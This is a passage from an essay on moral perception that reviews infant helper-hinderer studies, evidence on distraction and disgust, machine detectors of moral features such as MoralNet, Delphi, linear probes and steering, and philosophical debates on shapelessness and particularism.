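If babies already respond to right and wrong, experience might only refine an ability they are born with. The classic evidence is a 2007 study in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape that had eyes and was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

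Other laboratories had trouble replicating the result. One took detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but 16 of its 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Then 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together and published it as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the social version, 49.3 per cent preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than previously thought, develops later, or is absent, at least in the hill scenario.

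Researchers have tested infants' social preferences in several ways. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from 4,036 infants, including experiments on comforting and fair sharing, and estimates that 64 per cent prefer the kinder character. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* also argues that the evidence as a whole supports some early social evaluation. But 64 per cent is far below the 93 per cent (26 of 28 infants) in the original experiment. The pooled analysis also shows smaller effects in larger studies, as one would expect if small studies exaggerate, although it found no sign that researchers had withheld negative results.

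Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested five-day-old babies. Two looping films played side by side. In one, a ball pushed another ball up a slope it had been trying to climb, and in the other it pushed the climber down. The newborns looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. When the pushed ball never moved by itself, so that the push could not look like help, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The team repeated the social version with 18 more newborns, and 14 again looked longer at the helping. These are small groups, and the team lost access to newborns before it could repeat the control. Geraci and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such early responses are moral at all. A baby could simply prefer to watch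 agents whose movements agree.

Even a solid preference for helpers would leave most of the work to experience. Real people are rarely all helper or all hinderer, and in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants who watched characters behave inconsistently showed no preference for the one that had helped more often. They spent 52 per cent of their time looking at it. Older children and adults do keep changing. Decety et al. (2011) showed scenes of accidental and deliberate damage, to people and to objects, to 126 participants aged from 4 to 37. All ages thought deliberate harm about equally wrong, but the youngest felt the strongest sadness for the victims, and with age people drew finer distinctions about how malicious someone had been and how much punishment he deserved. Aristotle would have found this unsurprising. He held that nature makes people able to acquire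 the virtues and that habit does the rest. (Age also brings a more mature brain, of course, so a difference between a child and an adult isn't all down to practice.)

### Smells, lawnmowers and disgust

A skilled observer should ignore what doesn't matter, and famous experiments suggest people are bad at this. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them as background to a similar test of language models. Robert Baron reported in 1997 that shoppers were more willing to help a stranger near the smell of baking. Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon had a man drop an armful of books in the street, sometimes with his arm in a cast and sometimes with a lawnmower running nearby. With the mower off, 80 per cent of passers-by helped him when he wore the cast and 20 per cent when he didn't. With the mower on, the figures were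 15 and 10 per cent.

When the lawnmower was running, the cast made almost no difference to whether people helped. If the noise had merely put people in a bad mood, they might have helped less but still favoured the injured man. It seems more likely that they hurried past without noticing the cast than that they noticed it and didn't care. However, Mathews and Canon's 1975 study had few people in each condition, and nobody seems to have retested either the noise or the smell result on the scale of the infant replication.

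Researchers have tested much more thoroughly the claim that a disgusting smell or taste makes people condemn unrelated wrongdoing more severely, and they have found little support for it. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found a tiny average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for journals' preference for positive results, it fell to −0.01. Kendall Eskine and colleagues had reported in 2011 that people judged more harshly after a bitter drink, but when 11 laboratories led by Eric Ghelfi repeated the experiment with 1,137 people, they found no such effect overall. In 2014, David Johnson and colleagues used much larger samples to retest a related finding, that thoughts of cleanliness make people more lenient, and also failed to replicate it.

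Passing smells probably affect moral judgement less than is popularly believed. There is better evidence that distracted people give too little weight to intentions and that people who misperceive a cause blame the wrong party. Blum's cases suggest that discomfort with someone's pain can stop a manager from taking it in, and that a person lucky enough to benefit from an injustice can fail to notice it. Experience alone does not eliminate any of these failures, and a bad apprenticeship can make some of them worse.

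### What experience supplies that labels may lack

Engineers usually train a detector on descriptions of situations with labels such as "neglect" or "not neglect". The nurse learned differently, and her training included at least five things that a set of labelled log entries might leave out. The evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

- Emotion has the most evidence behind it. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, found that people with more activity in brain areas linked to empathy for pain judged harmful acts more severely. This shows that emotion goes along with severity, not that it improves anyone's judgement. Evidence about learning comes from Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999), who studied two adults with damage, dating from before they were 16 months old, to frontal areas that help connect emotion with decisions.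 Both reasoned poorly about moral questions, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults usually still know the right answers. Emotion may therefore matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it, though two patients are very few.

- Correction with reasons has some support. Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported in 1967 that middle-class children whose parents explained how their behaviour affected other people were more advanced on several measures of moral development than children whose parents relied on force. The link might run the other way, since it is easier to reason with a considerate child. But it is clear enough what a reason adds. A colleague who tells the nurse "that button's broken, he's fitting a new one by the bed" has corrected her verdict and also taught her what to check next time. The label "not neglect" would have done only the correcting.

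- People choose where to look. The nurse can walk over to the bed and try the button, but a detector gets an entry in which somebody else has already decided what was worth writing down. *Seeing and deciding to help* reports that younger adults who behave more generously also look longer at what others stand to gain or lose. Most of that research concerns sharing money, and it does not show that practice produces the habit.

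- Feedback from the people affected is mostly a matter of argument. The general research on expertise makes it plausible that an aide would learn from a resident's complaint, or from finding her on the floor. Moral learning is an awkward case, though, because the people who most need someone to notice them are often the least able to complain.

- First-hand stakes have only argument behind them. An aide who has herself lain in a hospital bed out of reach of the bell may know something about Mrs Tanner's night that no log entry conveys, and she will have to face Mrs Tanner in the morning. She may also be quicker to make excuses for herself, which a detector has no reason to do.

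## How machine detectors of moral features are built

Most learned detectors start from a large set of examples that people have already labelled. Training is much the same whatever the examples are. The program turns each example into numbers, combines them using adjustable values called *weights*, and produces an output. It compares the output with the label, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the engineers fix the weights and test the detector on examples they kept out of training. Detectors differ in their inputs, who supplied the labels, which weights training can change, and their outputs. These choices largely determine whether the finished system signals a morally relevant feature or something else, such as a verdict.

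### An early plan for moral attention

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) sketched a design solely for noticing morally relevant features. Taking the bus is not usually a moral matter, but in their example it becomes one when an elderly woman gets on and there are no free seats. Deciding that someone should give her their seat is easy. They argue that the main difficulty is being attentive enough to spot the situation.

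Robots can direct their attention with a "saliency map", which gives each point in a scene a number for how much it stands out. Engineers can build one by adding up the weighted values of chosen visual features, such as redness or an odd orientation, at every point, or by training a network on pictures and records of where people looked. Berberich and Diepold proposed a similar "moral saliency map", on which the woman would score highly, and more highly if the bus was full. A plain weighted sum could not do this, because a full bus would raise a healthy teenager's score as much as hers, so the map would have to represent how one feature changes the importance of another. They suggested that a machine might learn this from praise and thanks, or from watching good people, but conceded that a learned map could hardly give reasons for what it highlighted.

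They did not build the map, but of all the designs it comes closest to what Vance and Werner call attentional moral perception, because it shows where to look and leaves the judgement to something else.

### Sorting pictures into moral categories

In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort photographs by their moral content. The input to such a network is a grid of numbers giving the strength of each colour at each point in the photograph. The first layer of a *convolutional* network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At every position it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results, so a filter whose weights match a vertical edge produces a large number wherever the picture has one. The next layer applies its own filters to these results and can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers respond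 to larger patterns, such as wheels or faces. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the network outputs the category with the highest score.

MoralNet began as AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Lauer and colleagues continued its training on 2,352 images from a research collection of social and moral scenes, and kept 589 others for testing. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five basic kinds, each with a good and a bad side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Each image's label was the category that won a majority vote among its raters.

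MoralNet put about 161 of the 589 test images (27.4 per cent) in the right category. Guessing at random among ten categories would get about 59 right. MoralNet classified some images correctly in every category, so it had not just learned to repeat the most common label.

Lauer and colleagues trained simpler models on one kind of visual information each to see which kinds were useful. Models given only the picture's colours, or only its mix of coarse and fine detail, predicted very little. A model given only AlexNet's estimates of which objects were present reached 23.6 per cent, or about 139 images. MoralNet's lead over it is therefore about 22 images, small enough that it might shrink considerably on another test set. Most of MoralNet's performance could come from recognising objects, but the comparison does not prove this, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

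The team also showed 120 of the images to 30 people in a brain scanner. They could partly predict the activity in MoralNet's last layer from activity in the visual part of the brain, with an average correlation of 0.19, about 80 per cent of the highest value possible with such noisy recordings. The visual part of the brain also responds to objects, so if objects carry most of the information about the categories, the same correlation could arise without people seeing moral properties.

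MoralNet has no category for pictures in which nothing of moral interest is happening. A photograph of room 14 would therefore have to go in one of the moral categories, quite possibly "care", since it would show an elderly woman in bed with a full jug of water beside her. Some of the labels, such as "cheating", are thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, so a rater who applies them is already making a value judgement.

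### Predicting verdicts from text

The best-known text system is Delphi. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) first presented it as an attempt to teach machines a moral sense. A user types a short description of an act or situation, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad, or up to the individual and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". It also answers yes-or-no questions about moral statements.

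Its labels come from a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version, describe how they assembled it from four existing datasets:

- Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb about everyday situations, supplied about 1.5 million judgements.
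- Moral Stories, a set of short narratives with a moral and an immoral action, supplied 144,000.
- Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive and prejudiced online posts, supplied 28,000.
- ETHICS, a benchmark for language models, supplied 21,000 on simple, clear-cut cases.

Templates turned people's written moral judgements into questions and answers. In the judgement "it is rude to talk loudly in a library", for example, the act becomes the input and "it is rude" becomes the answer the machine learns to give. The people who wrote the judgements were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

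Delphi began as a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. Three days of further training on the Norm Bank adjusted those weights until the model's answers resembled the crowdworkers'. Much of the ability seems to have been there beforehand, since Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples (fewer than 2,000).

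Delphi's main reported score on unseen examples from the Norm Bank is 92.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues describe this in the preprint as how often Delphi predicts "the correct judgment", and in the journal version as how often its predictions match crowdworkers' labels. The second description is the accurate one, and they say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank.

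Delphi handles some changes of context well. It returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. Its mistakes are of several kinds:

- Some are mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the sort of unusual question that trips it up. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team as saying that it struggles with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.
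- It has trouble with quantities. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was "okay", and only at $15 billion did it become "wasteful".
- Its knowledge of other cultures is patchy. It returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.
- It has social biases. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them. For groups defined by wealth or class, the figure was 6.1 per cent.

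The last result depends partly on wording. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is, which is a reason to be cautious about what any of its answers mean.

The call-button entry shows that Delphi can also leave the detecting to its user. Delphi was trained mainly on brief descriptions, so a manager would probably type something like "moving a bedridden woman's call button out of her reach", and it could well return "it's wrong". For "moving a broken call button while an electrician fits a new one", it could return "it's okay". (These are plausible outputs, not recorded ones.) Both answers would be sensible, but the manager would already have picked one sentence out of the log and added that Mrs Tanner cannot leave her bed. She could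 instead paste in the whole entry, which is short enough, but Delphi would then return one verdict on an evening of mostly kind acts, and even a correct "it's wrong" would not show her which act was the problem.

Delphi therefore predicts verdicts rather than detecting features. The same network could be trained to do either, depending on whether its labels record that a resident cannot reach her call button or that the aide did wrong. A verdict label combines what was in the situation with how the labeller weighed it, and nobody can separate the two from the label alone. When Delphi gets the question about genocide and jobs wrong, its answer does not show whether it failed to detect the deaths or gave the jobs too much weight.

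Jiang and colleagues built a second version, Delphi-Hybrid, that makes some of the intermediate steps visible. It first rephrases the event and breaks it into parts. A separate program then adds common-sense inferences, for example about what the person wanted, which reveal features such as harm. The system checks the results against rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and collects Delphi's own verdicts on the event and its parts. It records where these judgements conflict and searches for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts unresolved. Accuracy improved by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions from the public website, but fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. A user who disagrees with the answer can at least find the rule or inference responsible.

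### Reading a model's internal states

Another design examines the model's internal representations instead of its answers. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network revises the list. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and ask whether moral differences correspond to a direction in that space.

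Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found one in BERT, an early language model. They fed it questions such as "Should I lie?", built around verbs that earlier work had ranked as positive, neutral or negative. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They call this the "moral direction", m. To score any other phrase, they take the list of numbers that represents it, u, multiply each number by the corresponding number in m, and add up the results:

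score = u · m

They scaled the scores so that "killing people" scored −1. Across the phrases they tested, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. "Killing time" scored 0.4, so the scores didn't depend on the verb alone. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing", although the students were evenly split on eating meat and most of the online group thought it was fine. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

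The calculation uses no labels, but the choice of verbs supplied much of the information that labels usually provide. When Schramowski and colleagues chose the verbs at random, the resulting direction correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all.

Later researchers have mostly used labels openly. The standard tool is the *linear probe*, a very small classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input:

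p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers inside the language model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bias, b, is a number that shifts the total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the feature is present. Training adjusts w and b so that p is near 1 for examples with the feature and near 0 for the others. It does not change the language model.

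In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes of this kind on OLMo-2, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for six kinds of moral concern. The sixth was liberty and oppression, a later addition to the theory behind MoralNet. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Another language model wrote most of them. For each sentence, h was the average of the 2,048-number lists for its words. All six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least one of the model's 16 layers. On an untrained version of OLMo-2, the same method averaged 51 per cent, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned from text.

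The perfect score is limited evidence, because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can easily fit 64 sentences. Only the held-out sentences count, and there were so few of them that a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. Probes for six non-moral matters, including tense and grammaticality, also reached 100 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson therefore calls the detection of moral content "a low bar" and instead compares the probes' directions, using the cosine of the angle between each pair. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.26 for the moral probes and 0.013 for the non-moral ones, so the six kinds of moral content have something in common inside the model while remaining distinct. The common element may just be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than their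 neutral partners, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves this possibility open.

Moral features are harder to detect in ordinary writing than in matched pairs. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's internal states over short scenarios about care and subtracted the average over scenarios about other things. They then scored real Reddit posts that people had labelled. In the models trained only on raw text, every direction separated the posts to some extent, but the scores of posts with the label and comparison posts differed by between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, even at the layer that worked best. To pass the study's test, a direction only had to rank a post with the label above a comparison post more than 55 per cent of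 the time, when chance is 50 per cent. The method and models differ from Reblitz-Richardson's, so the texts don't explain the whole gap between the two results, but the log from room 14 is more like a Reddit post than like half of a matched pair.

Even a probe that worked perfectly on the log would show only that the model's internal state contains information about the feature, not that the model uses it. For example, a toy model's internal state might consist of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, where h₁ is 1 when a sentence describes someone in need and 0 otherwise. A probe with w = (3, 0) and b = −1.5 gives p = σ(1.5), about 0.82, for sentences that describe someone in need and σ(−1.5), about 0.18, for the rest, so it classifies every sentence correctly. But if the model's next layer multiplies h₁ by zero and computes its answer from h₂ alone, the information about need has no effect on what the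 model does. Setting h₁ to zero for every sentence would leave the model's answers unchanged, even though the probe could no longer tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. Yu and colleagues did this by "steering", which means adding a multiple of a direction v to the model's internal state while it works:

h′ = h + αv

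Each model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to α. Pushing a model along the care direction made it rate care as more important, and pushing it the other way lowered that rating. So these directions are connected to what the models output, which a probe could not have shown.

Steering shows how a model responds when an experimenter strengthens or weakens a direction. A model could respond to that change and still make little use of the direction when it reads an ordinary log entry. To test this, researchers could remove the direction while the model handles ordinary cases and check whether it begins to miss people in need. The questionnaire measures which values a model endorses, but a model might rate care very highly without detecting that a call button is out of reach.

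Yu and colleagues also looked for something more specific than a whole category of concern. They used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a model's internal state into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at once. In one Llama model, the components related to care formed separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress, which are much closer to morally relevant features than "care" is. Another language model described the components based on passages that activated them, and people checked its descriptions. In 17 of the 20 cases the team tested, steering with the ten best-matching components changed the questionnaire answers at least as much as steering with the whole direction did.

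### Asking a language model for a list

The simplest design uses an existing general language model, so the user doesn't have to build anything. The user gives the model the log entry and asks it to list the morally relevant details, and the model answers in ordinary prose. Nobody has supplied labels for this task. The model's weights come from learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and usually from further training to give answers that people find helpful. The user can change only the wording of the request.

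Schramowski and colleagues tried an early version of the idea alongside their work on the moral direction. They gave BERT sentences such as "Stealing money is a [blank] behaviour" and recorded the words it ranked most likely. The top word was "criminal" for stealing money but "dangerous" for helping old people, and "normal" came second for harming strangers. Jiang and colleagues later compared Delphi with general models on the Norm Bank. GPT-3 agreed with the crowdworkers 60.2 per cent of the time, or 82.8 per cent when the request included some worked examples, and GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent without examples. The comparison gives little idea of how well a current model would pick out features, because it tested models that are now several generations old and asked them for verdicts.

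Given the call-button entry, a current model could return something like this:

- The aide moved the call button out of Mrs Tanner's reach, which may have left her unable to call for help.
- Mrs Tanner asked for the hall light to stay on, but the entry ends "Lights out at 9.40" and does not record whether anyone left it on for her.
- The entry does not mention whether she can get out of bed, whether the button works, or why the aide moved it.

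This answer is invented, but such models could produce all of it, and it is more useful to the manager than "it's wrong". A careful human reader might miss the second point. The third identifies the facts that could change the verdict. MoralNet and Delphi cannot return a point like that, and neither can a linear probe, which outputs one number for the feature its makers chose in advance.

A free-form list has its own weaknesses. Asking what matters morally suggests that something does, so the same request about a blameless evening might still produce three worrying points. Different wording may produce a different list. If the manager then asks whether the aide did wrong, the model's verdict need not depend on the features it listed, just as the toy model's answer did not depend on h₁. She could partly check this by deleting the sentence about the button and asking again. If the model still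 answered that the aide did wrong, she would know that its verdict did not depend on the first item on its list.

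## Whether moral features form a pattern that can be learned from examples

A probe, Delphi or a language model has to generalise from a limited number of examples to log entries that nobody has written yet. This can work only if the new cases resemble the old ones in some way that the system can detect. Some philosophers argue that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that anyone could state without moral terms. They call such terms *shapeless*. If they are right, a detector that sorts cases by their words or pixels seems bound to make mistakes eventually. A detector that kept getting new cases right might therefore seem to refute them.

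### The outsider and the word "cruel"

The idea comes from McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). His target was non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism. On the version he attacks, someone who calls an act cruel does two separable things. She responds to a feature that the act has whatever anyone's values are, and she takes up an attitude towards it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's case against this view from four premises, which come to roughly the following:

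1. People can apply at least some moral terms correctly or incorrectly, so that using them is more than venting a feeling.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any term that people can apply correctly or incorrectly picks out a kind of thing that exists independently of anyone's values.
3. If a term picks out such a kind, an outsider could in principle learn what it applies to, and predict its use in new cases, without trying to understand why people care about it.
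4. For at least one of the moral terms in premise 1, no outsider could do this.
5. So non-cognitivism is false.

McDowell accepts that someone can predict how a community will use "cruel" without sharing its values. Bernard Williams, who made a similar argument, thought that such an observer must still grasp the point of the word in imagination, which McDowell's outsider does not try to do.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes examples from Margaret Little that make premise 4 plausible. It might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a friend off the guest list for a party, while a spinal tap hurts but is not cruel. An outsider who had seen only the kick and the teasing might decide that "cruel" means "painful", and would then wrongly call the spinal tap cruel. He could add an exception for medical treatment, but some doctors are cruel, so he would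 need an exception to the exception. Shapelessness means that he would never finish adding exceptions, however clever he was.

R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, thought this plainly false. He said that a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness could learn which qualities people call kind, and predict that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes the qualities are purely descriptive, which is the point in dispute. But Blomberg also finds McDowell's argument weak, because premise 4 rests on an intuition about what an imaginary person could do. Non-cognitivists can also reject premise 2, as Simon Blackburn does. He requires only that people who react differently to different cases be able to draw some distinction between them.

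Väyrynen's main objection is that the same difficulty also arises outside morality. It is notoriously hard to say what all horses, or all painful experiences, have in common without using the words "horse" and "painful". He adds that even if the pattern behind "cruel" were too complicated for anyone to put into words or hold in mind, shapelessness would not follow, because shapelessness is supposed to be the claim that no such pattern exists. He finds no direct argument for that claim in the literature.

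### Features that change sides

Dancy, the best-known *particularist*, gives another reason to doubt that moral judgement follows a simple pattern. Particularists reject the generalist view that morality is best understood in terms of principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). Dancy supports his position with *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it.

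The Room 14 case is a mild example. Putting the call button out of reach counts against the aide if the button works, but doesn't matter if it is broken. If Mrs Tanner had become confused and begun winding the cord round her neck, putting the button out of reach would count in the aide's favour.

A small calculation shows how holism affects a learner. Suppose an aide is watching something. P is 1 if he enjoys it and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if he is seeing another person suffer and 0 otherwise. The values in this table are invented.

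| What happens | P | C | Value | P − C | P − C − 2PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He watches something harmless without pleasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He enjoys something harmless | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| He watches someone suffer without pleasure | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| He enjoys watching someone suffer | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

An additive score, a + bP + cC, gives each feature a fixed weight. The first three cases require a = 0, b = 1 and c = −1, which gives the fourth case a score of 0 instead of −2. No additive score can fit all four cases, because it gives pleasure the same effect everywhere, whereas here pleasure adds 1 when nobody suffers and subtracts 1 when somebody does.

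The product PC solves the problem because it is 1 only when both features are present. The formula P − C − 2PC equals (1 − 2C)P − C, so the weight on pleasure is 1 − 2C, which is +1 without suffering and −1 with it. A small neural network could compute the same formula with one internal unit, max(0, P + C − 1). This unit is also 1 only when both features are present, so a weight of −2 on it supplies the missing term. Nobody would need to program in the fact that pleasure can count either for or against.

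Holism is therefore compatible with an exact and even short pattern. But the example does not show that morality has such a pattern, because the formula, with a constant added, has four adjustable numbers and so could match any four values. A formula of the same type for 20 yes-or-no features could need 2²⁰ numbers, more than a million, and a particularist will say that the list of features never ends. For example, the aide's enjoyment may be innocent again if the person suffering is a marathon runner on the last hill who is glad of a cheering crowd.

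A generalist can also remove the reversal by dividing the features differently. If harmless pleasure is one feature, worth +1, and pleasure in suffering is another, worth −1, simple addition gives −2 for the fourth case. But the runner example shows that "pleasure in suffering" would need dividing too, and it is not obvious that anyone could do so without a moral word such as "innocent". Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz both argue that reasons do not reverse in the way Dancy claims, though they agree with him that morality has no exceptionless principles.

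The choice of labels also matters. If someone labelled the four cases only "bad" or "not bad", with every negative value counting as bad, a detector could get them all right by detecting suffering alone, without learning anything about pleasure.

### How anyone could learn a shapeless word

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, is a well-known reply to particularism. In their example, someone learns that an act breaks a promise and thinks it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and thinks it right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and thinks it wrong again. Each change of mind follows a new piece of descriptive information.

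People learn to make moral judgements from a finite number of cases, and then apply "right" and "wrong" to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common at the descriptive level. It would be like learning a made-up word for marbles that a teacher had picked by tossing a coin. A pupil could memorise which marbles the word applied to, but would have no idea whether it applied to the next one. So there must be a pattern to learn, even if nobody can state it. This is consistent with holism, and they were prepared to accept that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another.

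Dancy answered by pointing to neural networks. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, says Dancy hypothesised that such systems can generalise from cases they have learned to new ones without using any general principles. According to Blomberg, Dancy also appealed to *prototype* theories, which hold that to grasp a concept is to know typical examples and judge how closely other things resemble them. A beanbag resembles an armchair and an armchair resembles a dining chair, so a child can learn "chair" without finding one feature that all chairs share.

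This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a learner must have grasped a rule, but it helps the shapelessness claim much less. A trained network is a long calculation on non-moral inputs, such as numbers that stand for words. Written out in full, the calculation would specify exactly which inputs the network flags without using any moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could call that a pattern. A particularist could reply that Delphi's 11 billion weights mark off a set of sentences without revealing anything that those sentences have in common. Väyrynen, too, states the shapelessness thesis in terms of "real similarity" among the things a word applies to, and specifying those things might not show that they are similar in this way.

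The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a "pattern". One reasonable test is whether the calculation works for cases that weren't used to build it. A list of memorised answers would fail because it contains no answers for new cases. A network that does well on new cases has found some regularity connecting the descriptions with the labels, though it may not be the one that people follow.

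A machine may not learn the same pattern from examples that people do, because a finite set of examples always fits many patterns. McDowell takes this point from Wittgenstein and uses it in his own argument. A pupil who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10, but some other formula fits the same four numbers and continues differently. Blomberg notices that the point also counts against McDowell. If past use never settles future use, then an outsider might fail to master even a word for an ordinary natural kind, and premise 3 looks doubtful. In practice, learners settle on one continuation because they find it more natural than others. A child learning "cruel" already knows what it is like to be hurt or left out, whereas a network starts with different tendencies, and its training examples have to make up the difference.

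### Jack, Jill and learned prototypes

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building a small neural network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and most cases include motives or consequences. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is labelled "impermissible", while a case in which she kills him to defend herself and the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, is labelled "permissible". The network receives each case one phrase at a time through 8 input units, builds a representation of it in 24 internal units, and outputs a classification through a single unit.

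Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Four training cases, labelled "impermissible", involved killing someone and becoming free of an imposed burden. Another four, labelled "permissible", involved allowing someone to die with the same result. The test set contained 33 new cases of each kind, and the network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing someone to die as permissible.

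So the network generalised although nobody had given it a moral rule, much as Dancy had suggested. But Guarini thinks its behaviour is best described using modest rules he calls "contributory standards". A contributory standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but other features can outweigh it. In the weak version he uses, the feature's weight can also vary from case to case. The network classified the bare sentence "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible. In a case that included freedom from a burden, Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless code, and the network classified the result as permissible. He infers that, in the network, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it.

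Guarini found further evidence in the network's internal units. In one case, which he intends as a parallel to abortion after rape, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months. The network classified the case as impermissible, but its internal representation of the case was closer, on a statistical measure of distance, to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. This is easier to explain if the freedom counted toward permissibility and the killing against it than if the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as a single item.

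Guarini's argument works against an extreme holism on which features make no separate contributions, but his results do not refute Dancy's more moderate holism. The test with "Jack kills Jill" is also less independent of the training than it looks, because Guarini trained the network to classify each case while the phrases were still coming in, which gave it practice with the openings of longer cases. More importantly, the roles that features play in the network depend on the labels he chose. If he had made some motive count in favour of killing in one setting and against it in another, the network would have had to learn that reversal. The results therefore cannot show whether morality itself contains such reversals.

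Paul Churchland draws a bolder conclusion from neural networks, that moral knowledge itself consists of learned prototypes. As a network learns to sort cases, those it treats alike form clusters in the space of its internal states, and the middle of each cluster works like a typical example. On this view, recognising an act as cruel means registering that it falls near the prototype of cruelty. In *Rules*, Churchland argues that other animals have moral perception, moral reasoning and moral norms without any language, so explicit rules cannot be what guides them. He also discusses people who have lost their language through a stroke. His examples suggest that much social skill doesn't need stated rules, though some readers will doubt that the animals have morality.

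Prototypes explain why people recognise typical wrongs quickly and without reciting a principle. They explain less about room 14, because moving a call button to the windowsill looks much more like tidying up or drawing the curtains than like any typical act of cruelty or neglect. Someone who sees it as leaving a person helpless must already know which similarities matter. Guarini faces a version of this problem when he chooses his measure of distance. In one of his diagrams, a point is equally far from two clusters if he measures in a straight line, but nearer to one if he takes the spread of each cluster into account.

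Principles can be useful even if moral knowledge is mostly prototypes. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that even Dancy lets a principle serve as a "reminder" of the sort of importance a feature can have. A nurse who has learned from many cases might still find it useful to hear "always check that the button works".

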